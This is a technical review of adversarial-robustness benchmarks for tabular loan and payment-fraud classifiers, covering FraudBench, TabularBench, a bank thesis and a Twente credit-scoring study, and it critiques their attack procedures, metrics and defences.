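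### Four procedures for the same attack

Simonetto and colleagues designed CAPGD for constrained tabular data, but FraudBench's unconstrained procedure lets it change any column and does not check the result. Only 0.1% of the loans altered this way were valid.

The filtered procedure takes the same altered records and discards those that break a rule, much like the quarantine that *TabularBench* (2024) assumes.

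In the repaired procedure, the program corrects the record after each of the ten steps. On LCLD it recomputes the instalment, and on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it sets the largest entry in each one-hot block to 1 and the others to 0.

The last procedure adds a limit on what the attacker can reach. A mask m holds a 1 for every mutable column and a 0 for every immutable one, and the program multiplies each proposed step Δ by it:

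x_next = repair( clip( x_now + m · Δ ) ),

where "clip" brings the record back within the budget. A borrower can influence the loan amount, income, purpose or term, for example, but not the records of a credit bureau.

Zeng and colleagues report two main measures, PR-AUC and the number of valid flips. A valid flip is an altered record that satisfies every constraint and gets a different decision from the original. The results for the undefended neural network were as follows.

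| Procedure | LCLD PR-AUC | LCLD valid flips | IEEE-CIS PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS valid flips | Sparkov PR-AUC | Sparkov valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Filtered | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| Repaired | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| Repaired, mutable columns only | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

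### Loans: the rules cost the attacker nothing

A tester who filtered the LCLD results would find 3.7 valid flips and might conclude that the network was nearly immune to attack. The attack that satisfied the instalment formula found hundreds of times as many valid flips within the same budget.

Obeying the rules didn't make the network any harder to fool. In the repaired procedure, 73.2% of flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. When the attacker was also restricted to mutable columns, every flip was valid and the total was again about 2,830. PR-AUC was 0.105 in both cases, as it was for the unconstrained attack. The unconstrained attack broke the rules because its design did nothing to discourage this, and the filter then removed nearly all of its successful flips.

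Taking columns away from the attacker raised the number of valid flips from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, probably because it prevented rule violations that the repair on LCLD does not fix. That repair enforces only the instalment formula, so the attack could still break other rules, such as the one that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. An attacker who cannot change credit-bureau columns cannot break a rule that involves only those columns.

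Silva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used their tool, AURORA, to test a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions. AURORA scores robustness out of 100, both as an average over several attacks and for the worst case. Under image-style attacks, whose invalid or distant records AURORA heavily discounts, the model averaged 83 and scored 73 in the worst case. Under attacks adapted to tables, it averaged 65 and scored 13 in the worst case. Most of that drop came from A2PM, an attack built for tabular data, which changed 89.2% of the model's decisions while staying within AURORA's limit for a plausible distance.

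The timing of the repair also affects the result. Silva and colleagues repaired records once, after the attack had finished, and the success rate of one attack fell from 81.8% to 42.9%, partly because a corrected record may no longer fool the model. FraudBench's repaired procedure, like the original CAPGD, reduces this problem by correcting the record at every step of the attack.

### Payments: a valid record may still be out of reach

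On IEEE-CIS, the repair raised the number of valid flips from 0 to 93.7. This time, however, then limiting the attack to mutable columns removed nearly all of its effect on the model. Valid flips fell to 4.3, total flips fell from about 198 to about four, and PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to the 0.433 measured without an attack.

Zeng and colleagues explain the contrast by how much the mutable columns overlap with the predictive ones. On LCLD, the columns a borrower could change influenced the score enough to ruin the ranking completely. In IEEE-CIS, much of the signal seems to lie in columns that the payment company fills in, so a fraudster who controls only the visible details of a purchase can change little of what the model relies on.

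Whether a record is valid is therefore a separate question from whether an attacker can produce it. If a payment company stores an internal count of a card's past purchases, a record with a count of 12 instead of 3 may satisfy every rule, but a fraudster cannot simply write 12 into the company's database. A borrower may be able to enter an income of minus 5,000 dollars, but the lender's software will reject it.

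The result depends heavily on which columns the tester marks as mutable, and the paper gives examples of these columns instead of a complete list. For LCLD, the interest rate matters most. The lender sets it partly based on perceived risk, so it is likely to be one of the most informative columns, and the borrower cannot choose it. If the mask allowed the rate to change, the 2,832.3 flips would overstate what borrowers could do. For IEEE-CIS, Zeng and colleagues describe their own mask as conservative, and a fraudster who could change more columns would do better than 4.3.

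The budget of 0.1 also stops the attacks from switching categories, because the original category always keeps the largest entry in its one-hot block and the repair restores it. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the repair therefore has the same effect as making the categories immutable. This is why Sparkov's PR-AUC rises from 0.005 to 0.440, since much of the damage from the unconstrained attack came from payments that were 90% one category and 10% several others. But a real fraudster can often buy a different kind of product or use a different merchant. FraudBench didn't test such switches, so its counts for the payment datasets may be too low.

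### How low can PR-AUC go?

The network's PR-AUC of 0.308 on unaltered LCLD loans is unimpressive, since random ranking would score about 0.20. Under attack it fell to 0.105, which is worse than random. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that PR-AUC has a minimum above zero. Even a model that ranks every negative case ahead of every positive one has some precision once it has flagged everything. If π is the share of positives, the minimum is

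1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π.

For π = 0.2 this gives a minimum of 0.107. The reported 0.105 is at that minimum, allowing for a slightly lower share of defaults in the attacked records, so the attack almost exactly reversed the ranking.

The percentage falls in FraudBench are a misleading way to compare the two models, because the lowest possible PR-AUC is above zero and differs between datasets. PR-AUC fell by 65.9% for the loan network on LCLD, which is about the largest fall possible on that dataset. It fell by 82.6% for the payment network on IEEE-CIS, but the score under attack was 0.075, still about twice the 0.035 of random ranking. Boyd and colleagues recommend subtracting the minimum and rescaling so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. On that scale, the loan network falls from about 0.22 to 0, and the payment network from about 0.42 to 0.06.

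FraudBench counts a flip in either direction, and the complete reversal of the ranking suggests that its attack alters good and bad cases alike. The attack makes defaulters look safe and reliable borrowers look risky, but only the first change helps an applicant. If only risky borrowers altered their records, the ranking would degrade less.

The flip counts have the same problem, and Zeng and colleagues don't state how many records they attacked. Readers can't turn 2,832.3 into a success rate, or tell how many of those flips were bad loans that the model would now approve. The count is good evidence that filtering misses valid attacks, but readers can't reliably use it to judge how exposed a lender would be.

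### Rankings of models

CAPGD needs gradients, so it cannot attack XGBoost. To compare the three kinds of model, Zeng and colleagues therefore used *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a black-box attack that needs only the model's scores. It tries random changes one at a time within the budget, keeps those that move the score in the right direction, and stops as soon as the decision changes. For images, each change covers a square of neighbouring pixels, because that works well against image-processing networks. The columns of a table have no natural neighbours, so the attack may be less efficient there.

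| Dataset | Procedure | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| LCLD | Unconstrained | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| LCLD | Filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | Filtered | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the order of the models reverses completely. The neural network has the best PR-AUC under the unconstrained attack and the worst after filtering. On LCLD, XGBoost leads under the unconstrained attack, but the ensemble leads after filtering, by only 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost leads under both procedures, while the other two models swap places. On CCFD, the order stays the same.

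Zeng and colleagues correctly conclude that the choice of test procedure can change which model a firm selects, but the filtered scores may not measure robustness. The paper defines these scores as coming from the altered records that pass the filter. Yet no record altered by CAPGD passed it on IEEE-CIS or Sparkov, and the reported scores of 0.433 and 0.626 equal those without an attack. The most likely explanation is that the program put the original record back whenever it discarded an altered one. The neural network's filtered scores under Square Attack are also within 0.003 of its scores on unaltered data. If the same is true of the other models, the reversal on IEEE-CIS means that XGBoost is the best of the three on ordinary payments and the worst under an attack that ignores the rules.

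A bank would want to know which model best resists valid attacks by someone with limited reach, but neither ranking shows this. FraudBench ran Square Attack only in the unconstrained and filtered procedures, so it has no such result for XGBoost. MOEVA could provide one, but Zeng and colleagues leave a broader comparison with MOEVA and CAA to future work.

### XGBoost at 0.774 and at 0.002

On the CCFD card-fraud data, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002, about what random ranking would score, under HopSkipJump, another black-box attack. The two attacks probably had different budgets. If the budgets were equal, the gap would mean that Square Attack had missed nearly all the weaknesses that HopSkipJump found.

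Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed their attack for someone who sees only the model's final decision, without any score. It starts from an input that already gets a different decision and moves it towards the original until the decision is about to change back. It then tries small random changes around that point, notes which side of the boundary each one lands on, and uses the answers to estimate which way to step next. Repeating this brings the input closer and closer to the original. The problem it solves is

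minimise the distance between x′ and x, subject to the model deciding differently on x′ and x.

Square Attack looks for a successful change within a fixed distance of the original record, while HopSkipJump looks for a success at any distance and reports the distance it needed. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (*art.attacks.evasion*), a common software library for such tests, Square Attack has a setting for the largest allowed change and HopSkipJump has none. FraudBench doesn't name the library it used. It gives a budget of 0.1 for Square Attack but none for HopSkipJump, and it doesn't mention discarding altered records that ended up too far from the originals.

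When Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump without constraints in the AURORA test, the altered records lay at a typical distance of 147 from the originals, far above AURORA's limit of about 4 for a plausible change. One column that should contain only 0 or 1 reached 247,739. The attack changed 81.8% of the decisions, but the effective rate was 0.12% after AURORA discounted the distant records.

On the other datasets, XGBoost scored similarly under the two attacks: 0.179 under Square Attack and 0.185 under HopSkipJump on LCLD, and 0.037 and 0.060 on IEEE-CIS. This similarity doesn't show that the budgets matched, because HopSkipJump, as Chen and colleagues formulated it, reverses the model's decisions, including its mistakes. A weak loan model makes many mistakes for the attack to correct. The HopSkipJump figures also come from only one seed on LCLD and two on IEEE-CIS, because the attack is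 slow.

Square Attack may still be weak against trees, because many small random changes would cross no split and so leave the model's output unchanged, giving the search no guidance. Reporting HopSkipJump's success rate at several distances, including 0.1, would help separate the two explanations. Without those rates, 0.774 and 0.002 cannot be treated as estimates of the same quantity.

Even a matched budget would be hard to interpret in financial terms. If most payments are about 20 dollars but a few large ones raise the standard deviation to 250 dollars, the attacker is allowed to change each amount by 25 dollars, enough to make a typical payment negative. Rules against negative amounts may account for many of the IEEE-CIS flips that remained invalid after the repair, since the repair covered only categories. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a first stress test and suggest adding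 limits based on money, profit and the attacker's costs.

### Defences

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences. Adversarial training adds records altered by CAPGD to the network's training data. Input validation, which they implemented as z-score clipping, moves any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. The third defence replaces the network with the ensemble. On every dataset except CCFD, which has no constraints, the attack changed only mutable columns and repaired the altered records to satisfy the constraints.

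| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Z-score clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with constraints. The gain on LCLD is far larger than the variation between seeds. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are only slightly larger than that variation, and three seeds are too few to be confident in them.

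The LCLD result needs more checking than it received. The adversarially trained network scored 0.316 under attack, slightly above the undefended network's 0.308 without an attack, so the attack may have stopped working properly. Adversarial training could also have improved the network's ordinary performance, but the paper doesn't report how the defended models score on unaltered records. The network faced the same ten-step attack in the test as in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that many image defences looked strong because they disrupted the gradients that attacks rely on. Square Attack avoids this problem because it uses no gradients, so running it on the defended network, with the same repair and mask, would have been a natural check. The result supports the claim that adversarial training protects a loan network against this version of CAPGD, but it doesn't show how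 the network would fare against a stronger search such as MOEVA's.

The small attack budget largely explains why z-score clipping failed. An attacker who can move a number by a tenth of a standard deviation might raise an income from 1.0 to 1.1 standard deviations above the average, which clipping at 3 leaves unchanged. Clipping mostly changes extreme values already in the data, and an unusually large payment can be a useful sign of fraud. Losing that information may be why clipping lowered the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. The test did not evaluate ordinary validation, such as recomputing an instalment or comparing a stated income with a payslip.

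The ensemble's scores are the hardest to explain. On IEEE-CIS it scored lower against an attacker limited to mutable columns (0.030) than under the unconstrained Square Attack, which could change every column (0.063). The two figures come from different attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But one of the ensemble's three members is XGBoost, which has no gradients for CAPGD to follow, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they ran the attack on the combination. Without that explanation, the low scores are weak grounds for rejecting ensembles. The high score on CCFD, which has only about ten frauds, is no better a reason to adopt them.

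## TabularBench and adversarial training of neural networks

FraudBench tested adversarial training on one neural network and used the same attack for training and testing. *TabularBench*, published two years earlier, covers five network designs and tests them with CAA, which combines gradient and search attacks. On Lending Club loans, adversarial training made two networks much more robust to the attack, which had almost completely defeated them before. It barely helped a third, and it left the other two flagging few or no bad loans.

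### What the benchmark contains

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy looked for public datasets with real records, two possible outcomes and known relations between columns. Only five qualified. One, LCLD, is financial, and the others cover botnet traffic, phishing addresses, malware and the survival of intensive-care patients. The benchmark tests the same five neural networks as the 2024 attack study. On LCLD their ROC AUC ranges from 0.709 to 0.722, compared with 0.723 for XGBoost, but the benchmark does not attack XGBoost.

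For each dataset, the researchers trained every network in 14 ways, combining ordinary or adversarial training with either no synthetic data or one of six kinds. The detailed results cover 270 models and leave out the malware dataset, on which every network withstood the attack without any defence.

The test uses the same L2 budget (0.5) and scoring rules as the 2024 attack study. Because only charged-off loans count, "accuracy" in the main results means recall.

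### Lending Club loans before and after adversarial training

These are the LCLD results without synthetic data.

| Test and training | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary training | 69.5% | 68.3% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| No attack, adversarial training | 73.9% | 69.5% | 65.5% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| CAA, ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 0.4% |
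| CAA, adversarial training | 70.3% | 63.0% | 10.4% | 12.1% | 0.0% |

On LCLD, adversarial training improved robust accuracy for three of the five networks, although Simonetto and colleagues write that it does so in all cases. The gains for TabTransformer and RLN are very large. Disrupted gradients alone are unlikely to explain them, because CAA includes a gradient-free search.

STG's fall from 53.6% to 12.1% came from flagging far fewer bad loans even without an attack, not from a loss of resistance to attack. Of the bad loans it flagged without an attack, 81% stayed flagged under attack before adversarial training, and 78% did afterwards. VIME, by contrast, still flagged 65.5% of bad loans without an attack, but missed about five in six of those under attack.

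Adversarial training worked more consistently on the phishing data, where robust accuracy rose for all five networks. For example, it rose from 8.9% to 56.7% for TabTransformer and from 58.0% to 90.0% for STG.

### The networks that collapsed

The appendix uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to identify models that have stopped working. Let TP be the bad loans that the model flags, FN the bad loans it misses, FP the good loans it flags and TN the good loans it approves. Then

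MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. A model that gives every applicant the same answer also scores 0, by convention.

After adversarial training, TabNet approved every borrower. Its accuracy was 79.9% because that share of borrowers repaid, but its recall and MCC were 0. Its ROC AUC was still 0.656, so it could still rank borrowers by risk to some extent, but all its scores were on one side of the threshold. A lender could probably recover a weak but working model by moving the threshold. The same may be true of STG, whose ROC AUC fell only from 0.709 to 0.679 while its recall dropped to 17.2%.

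TabNet also collapsed under ordinary training when the researchers added synthetic loans from two of the generators, GOGGLE and WGAN. To look for a fault in WGAN's loans, they compared the distributions of loan amount, term, interest rate, instalment, sub-grade and outcome with those in loans from two generators that had caused no collapse. They also trained a classifier to tell WGAN's loans from those of one of the other generators, and it did no better than chance. They concluded that no evident property of the data explained the collapse.

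The detailed results suggest that TabNet itself caused the collapses. Every LCLD model with an MCC of 0 is a TabNet, and the other four networks did not collapse when trained on the same WGAN-generated loans. Under adversarial training, TabNet collapsed in six of seven versions, including the one without synthetic data.

TabNet's collapse and VIME's 10.4% may each reflect a single unlucky training run. The results are averages over five random seeds, but the spread in accuracy without an attack is zero for every model. Five separately trained networks would almost certainly differ a little, so the seeds seem to have varied only the attack.

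### Adding synthetic loans

The best-performing defences in image research often combine adversarial training with extra data. To test this combination on tabular data, TabularBench trained five generators on each dataset and produced 100 synthetic records for every real one. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN each train one network to produce records and another to tell them from real ones. TVAE learns to compress records into short codes and rebuild them, so that new codes yield new records. GOGGLE learns which columns depend on which others and generates each column from those it is linked to.

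The sixth method, Cutmix, needs no trained generator. It takes two records of the same class and combines half the columns of one with the remaining columns of the other. Two charged-off loans might produce a third with the income and purpose of the first and the amount and term of the second. The new loan could also get an instalment that doesn't match its amount, unless a later step corrects it.

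During training, each batch of real records comes with an equal number of synthetic ones. In adversarial training, the program attacks half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones and leaves the rest unaltered. Testing uses only real records.

The table gives robust accuracy on LCLD after adversarial training. It omits TabNet, whose only model with an MCC above 0 scored 0.023.

| Synthetic data | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
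|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 63.0% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| CTGAN | 78.5% | 54.3% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| TVAE | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Cutmix | 71.0% | 47.0% | 52.9% | 36.2% |
| GOGGLE | 60.5% | 32.0% | 53.2% | 68.2% |
| TableGAN | 56.4% | 47.9% | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| WGAN | 62.8% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.7% |

No source of synthetic data was best in every case. CTGAN gave the highest figure for three networks, but RLN did worse with it than with no synthetic data. Synthetic data without adversarial training gave almost no protection. TabTransformer never exceeded 10.1%, and RLN and VIME stayed at 2% or less.

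Simonetto and colleagues describe Cutmix as often the best method, in 7 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. Their detailed results do not support this, because under adversarial training Cutmix does not have the highest robust accuracy in any of the 20, though it comes second for TabTransformer on LCLD. The count of seven may exclude some generators or use another measure, but the paper does not explain it.

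### What robust accuracy leaves out

Robust accuracy in this benchmark depends only on the charged-off loans, about a fifth of the data, so a model that refuses every applicant gets a perfect score. TabNet with adversarial training and GOGGLE data does refuse every applicant. It has a robust accuracy of 100%, a recall of 100%, a precision of 20.1% and an MCC of 0.

The less extreme cases matter more, because a model can be strict enough to look robust without being useless. The appendix gives enough information to calculate how many good borrowers each model would refuse. Of 1,000 LCLD loans, about 201 end in default and 799 do not. TabTransformer with ordinary training has a recall of 69.9%, so it flags about 140 of the defaults. Its precision is 31.4%, so those 140 are among about 447 flagged loans. The other 307 are good loans, which means the model would refuse 38% of good borrowers.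 The last column of the table below comes from the same calculation.

| Network and training | Robust accuracy | Recall | Precision | MCC | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 7.9% | 69.9% | 31.4% | 0.254 | 38% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial | 70.3% | 73.8% | 29.3% | 0.233 | 45% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial with CTGAN | 78.5% | 80.3% | 27.1% | 0.212 | 54% |
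| RLN, ordinary | 0.0% | 68.5% | 31.8% | 0.255 | 37% |
| RLN, adversarial | 63.0% | 69.3% | 30.9% | 0.245 | 39% |
| VIME, ordinary | 2.4% | 67.1% | 31.8% | 0.251 | 36% |
| VIME, adversarial with TVAE | 66.1% | 68.4% | 30.8% | 0.240 | 39% |
| VIME, adversarial with CTGAN | 76.8% | 80.3% | 27.5% | 0.220 | 53% |
| STG, ordinary | 53.6% | 66.0% | 31.7% | 0.245 | 36% |
| STG, ordinary with CTGAN | 59.5% | 84.1% | 26.6% | 0.215 | 58% |
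| STG, adversarial with TVAE | 67.8% | 68.7% | 30.7% | 0.239 | 39% |
| STG, adversarial with CTGAN | 81.2% | 83.3% | 26.6% | 0.212 | 58% |

Apart from the TabNet that rejects every borrower, the three models with the highest robust accuracy would each reject more than half of all good borrowers. All three used CTGAN, and the appendix suggests why they reject so many. One of its statistical tests measures the largest gap between two distributions, which for a yes-or-no column is the difference in shares. By that measure, the share of defaults in CTGAN's synthetic loans was 19 percentage points higher than in WGAN's and 29 points higher than in TableGAN's. A network trained on more defaults will tend to predict more of them. This also weakens the paper's finding that CTGAN is the best source for performance without an attack, at least on LCLD. Recall rose, but no synthetic data raised the ROC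 AUC of any network under ordinary training.

But strictness doesn't fully explain the benefit of adversarial training. STG with CTGAN data refuses 58% of good borrowers under either kind of training, yet its robust accuracy is 59.5% with ordinary training and 81.2% with adversarial training. VIME with ordinary training and CTGAN data refuses 48% of good borrowers but has a robust accuracy of only 1.8%.

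For a lender, RLN with adversarial training and the TVAE models look like better choices than the models with the highest scores. Adversarial training raises RLN's robust accuracy from 0 to 63.0% and the share of good borrowers refused by two percentage points. Choosing CTGAN over TVAE for STG would catch about 27 more defaults per 1,000 applications if every bad borrower attacked, but would also turn away about 150 more good customers.

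Whether adversarial training saves a lender money also depends on how many applicants attack. For every 1,000 applications, it makes TabTransformer refuse about 51 more good borrowers. It also catches about 8 more defaults if nobody attacks and about 125 more if every bad borrower does. If a default costs the lender five times the profit on a good loan, the defence pays for itself once about 2% of bad borrowers attack. If a default costs only three times that profit, about 8% must attack. Both estimates assume that real attackers would do as well as CAA, which has full access to the model. The models' approval thresholds are also strict, and few lenders would refuse 38% of good applicants. The paper doesn't report how well the networks resist attack at a more lenient threshold.

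The benchmark's public leaderboard can make models that flag too many connections look best. A June 2024 screenshot shows STG models ranked by robust accuracy on the botnet data. The top model flags 98.3% of botnet connections, but only 1.3% of the connections it flags are botnet traffic. The leaderboard also shows precision and MCC in other columns.

### Do accurate models become robust ones?

Simonetto and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack is a poor predictor of robustness under ordinary training, but a much better one after adversarial training. On LCLD, the correlation between the two is 0.15 (not statistically significant) under ordinary training and 0.76 after adversarial training.

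The second figure, a correlation of 0.76, is weaker evidence than it appears. Accuracy again means recall on bad loans, and an attack can only lower it, so a model that flags few bad loans must also have low robust accuracy. Calculating the correlation from the published results gives 0.76 if the six models with an MCC of 0 are left out. Two of the remaining 29 flag fewer than one in six bad loans, and without those two the correlation is about 0.56. A network can also depart far from the pattern. After adversarial training, VIME without synthetic data has the second-highest ROC AUC of the 29 models (0.713) but the lowest robust accuracy.

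An attack that ignores the domain constraints is also a poor guide to robustness, because the test discards the invalid records the attack produces, as FraudBench's filter does. On LCLD, such an attack left every model's measured accuracy practically unchanged.

### A second financial dataset, from a bank

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, Simonetto (2024) repeated most of these tests on 1,093,587 labelled records from BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank that helped fund the benchmark. The models classify records as "accepted" or "rejected". Simonetto does not describe the columns' contents, but the reported precision and recall imply that about 36% of the records are in the rejected class, so this is not a rare-fraud problem. The table gives robust accuracy on the rejected class.

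| Training | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3% | 73.0% | 26.2% | 19.2% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 75.5% | 77.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial with the best synthetic data | 74.8% | 39.2% | 0.3% | 70.2% | 31.9% |

RLN again became much more robust, while its MCC fell only from 0.418 to 0.415. TabNet collapsed again, so its collapse on LCLD is less likely to have been a single unlucky run. TabTransformer, the biggest success on LCLD without synthetic data, got worse here unless synthetic data was added. Even without a defence, the attack lowered STG's accuracy only from 73.4% to 73.0%. STG may resist the attack because it learns to ignore some columns, perhaps including those the attacker could change, but the thesis doesn't test this.

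The last row overstates how well the defence works, because Simonetto chose, for each network, the synthetic data that gave the highest robust accuracy. Even so, synthetic data did not consistently improve adversarial training on the bank's data. A lender could not safely choose a defence from the LCLD results alone and would have to test the defence on its own model and records.

On the bank's data too, models with similar overall accuracy could differ greatly in the errors they made. Two STG models had accuracies of 66.2% and 66.3%, but one caught 74.6% of the records it should have rejected and the other caught 11.5%.

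### Why only adversarial training, and only one distance

Adversarial training is the only type of defence that Simonetto and colleagues tested. They argue that it is the only reliable one and that every other type fails once an attacker knows about it and adapts. This is a fair description of many defences against image attacks, but it is too sweeping as a general rule, because a defence with a mathematical proof holds against any attack within its stated limits. Their argument also implies that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks, but they acknowledge in the NeurIPS version of the paper that they ran none.

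TabularBench varied the strength of its attack, CAA, using up to 100 gradient steps instead of 10, up to 1,000 generations of search instead of 100, and L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5. It reports that the best models trained with synthetic data stayed robust against the longer searches. The defended networks are therefore less likely to have survived only because the attack stopped too early, although a different attack may still find adversarial examples that a longer run of CAA misses.

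All these tests measure the size of a change by L2 distance. The standard budget of 0.5 is again too small to switch a category such as loan purpose, so the LCLD results in the tables cover only changes to numeric features. The software accepts other distances, but TabularBench reports results only for L2.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) object that most research tests a defence only against the attack it was built for. They trained credit models on one kind of attack and tested them on others.

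## A peer-to-peer lending study of training against one attack and facing another

Niewzwaag and colleagues, at the University of Twente, trained a credit model in six ways and tested each version in five ways. Their transformer had a ROC AUC of 0.905 on unaltered Lending Club loans and 0.868 under FGSM. After training on FGSM examples, it scored 0.980 under FGSM but only 0.858 under random noise. They conclude that robustness to one kind of attack carries over poorly to another. The 0.980 needs to be explained before this conclusion can be relied on, because it is higher than the 0.905 scored without any attack.

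### Six ways to train, five ways to test

The dataset has 396,030 loans and 28 columns, and about a fifth of the loans ended in default. The three model families are logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer adapted to tables. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained one version of each on ordinary loans and five more versions of each on a blend of 80% ordinary loans and 20% loans altered with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, salt-and-pepper noise or a mix of all four.

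FGSM and PGD could change each permitted column, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by up to 0.1. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of its changes. It approximates the model by a straight line at the current record, takes the shortest step that would cross the decision boundary on that approximation, and repeats. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a tenth of the permitted values to their column's minimum or maximum and swaps some categories for other valid ones.

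The permitted columns were income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, the share of that credit in use, loan purpose and zip code. Only the noise could change loan purpose and zip code, while the other three attacks changed just the four numeric columns. This restriction greatly weakened FGSM and PGD. In a preliminary test with every column open, FGSM lowered ROC AUC to 0.78 and PGD to 0.74, but with four columns both left it at about 0.87.

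The changes could still be large. If the highest income left after data cleaning is $1 million, a borrower can add $100,000. The attacks also ignore the link between income and the debt ratio. If a borrower with the median income of $64,000 and a ratio of 17 claims to earn $164,000 but has the same debts, the ratio should fall to 6.6.

The table gives the transformer's ROC AUC.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
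|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Small differences in this grid mean little, because the paper's appendix has a second set of averages for the same combinations, and some differ from the grid's by about 0.03. For instance, the neural network with mixed training scores 0.912 under FGSM in one table and 0.943 in the other.

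### Why 0.980 is a warning

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give a common definition of robustness as worst-case loss, the same average that adversarial training tries to minimise. Leaving a record alone is within any budget, so

average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ≥ average of L(θ, x, y).

Worst-case performance therefore cannot be better than performance without an attack. The same is true of ROC AUC when only defaulters attack. Each defaulter submits the permitted version of their application with the lowest risk score, and the original is one of the options, so no defaulter's score can rise. Good borrowers' scores do not change, so any pair of borrowers that the model ranked wrongly before the attack stays wrongly ranked.

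The FGSM-trained transformer breaks this rule. It flags 68.4% of defaulters who submit their real applications and 94.4% of those who use the attack. A defaulter is less likely to be flagged with a real application, so 0.980 does not measure the model's worst case.

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool altered only the defaulters in the test. The ordinary transformer approves 84.0% of good borrowers with or without these attacks, which would be very unlikely if their records had changed too. If Niewzwaag and colleagues made the training examples in the same way, every altered loan in the training data was a default. For example, if the attack adds $100,000 to income and cuts the debt ratio, the training data contain many defaulters with high incomes, low debt ratios and the poor credit grades of much riskier borrowers, but few honest applicants with this combination. The model can then learn to treat the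 combination as a sign of default.

Niewzwaag and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that FGSM and PGD apply a shift of fixed size, which the trained model learns to recognise. They still present the result as a large gain in robustness, and they attribute the smaller gains from DeepFool training to a real hardening of the decision boundary. But the DeepFool-trained transformer also scores slightly higher under DeepFool (0.907) than without an attack (0.903), so the claim about hardening needs a better test too.

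Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same anomaly in image classifiers. Networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of its step, so the altered image contains information about that label, which the network learns to use. They recommended using the model's predicted label instead, although *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even without true labels.

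In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the effect disappeared with attacks that take many steps, presumably because those attacks produce more varied outputs. In the Twente study, it was just as strong under PGD, which takes 40 steps. The small number of columns may explain this. If PGD pushes each of the four up or down to the edge of the budget, only 16 combinations are possible, so its output is about as predictable as FGSM's.

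A model trained against one attack may have little protection against another that searches more effectively within the same limit on changes to the input. In a study by Kurakin and colleagues, one network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack it had trained on, but 1.5% under a many-step version.

### Which model did the attacks target?

Niewzwaag and colleagues don't say whether they generated new test attacks for each trained model, but their logistic regression results suggest they did not. Logistic regression ranks applicants by a linear score, so an FGSM step that uses the model's own weights lowers the risk score of every defaulter it changes and cannot improve the ranking. Yet the FGSM-trained logistic regression scores 0.898 without an attack and 0.947 under FGSM, and the share of defaulters it flags rises from 71.0% to 86.8%. Unless the attack code has a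 fault, they must have generated the altered loans from a different model, most likely the one trained on ordinary loans.

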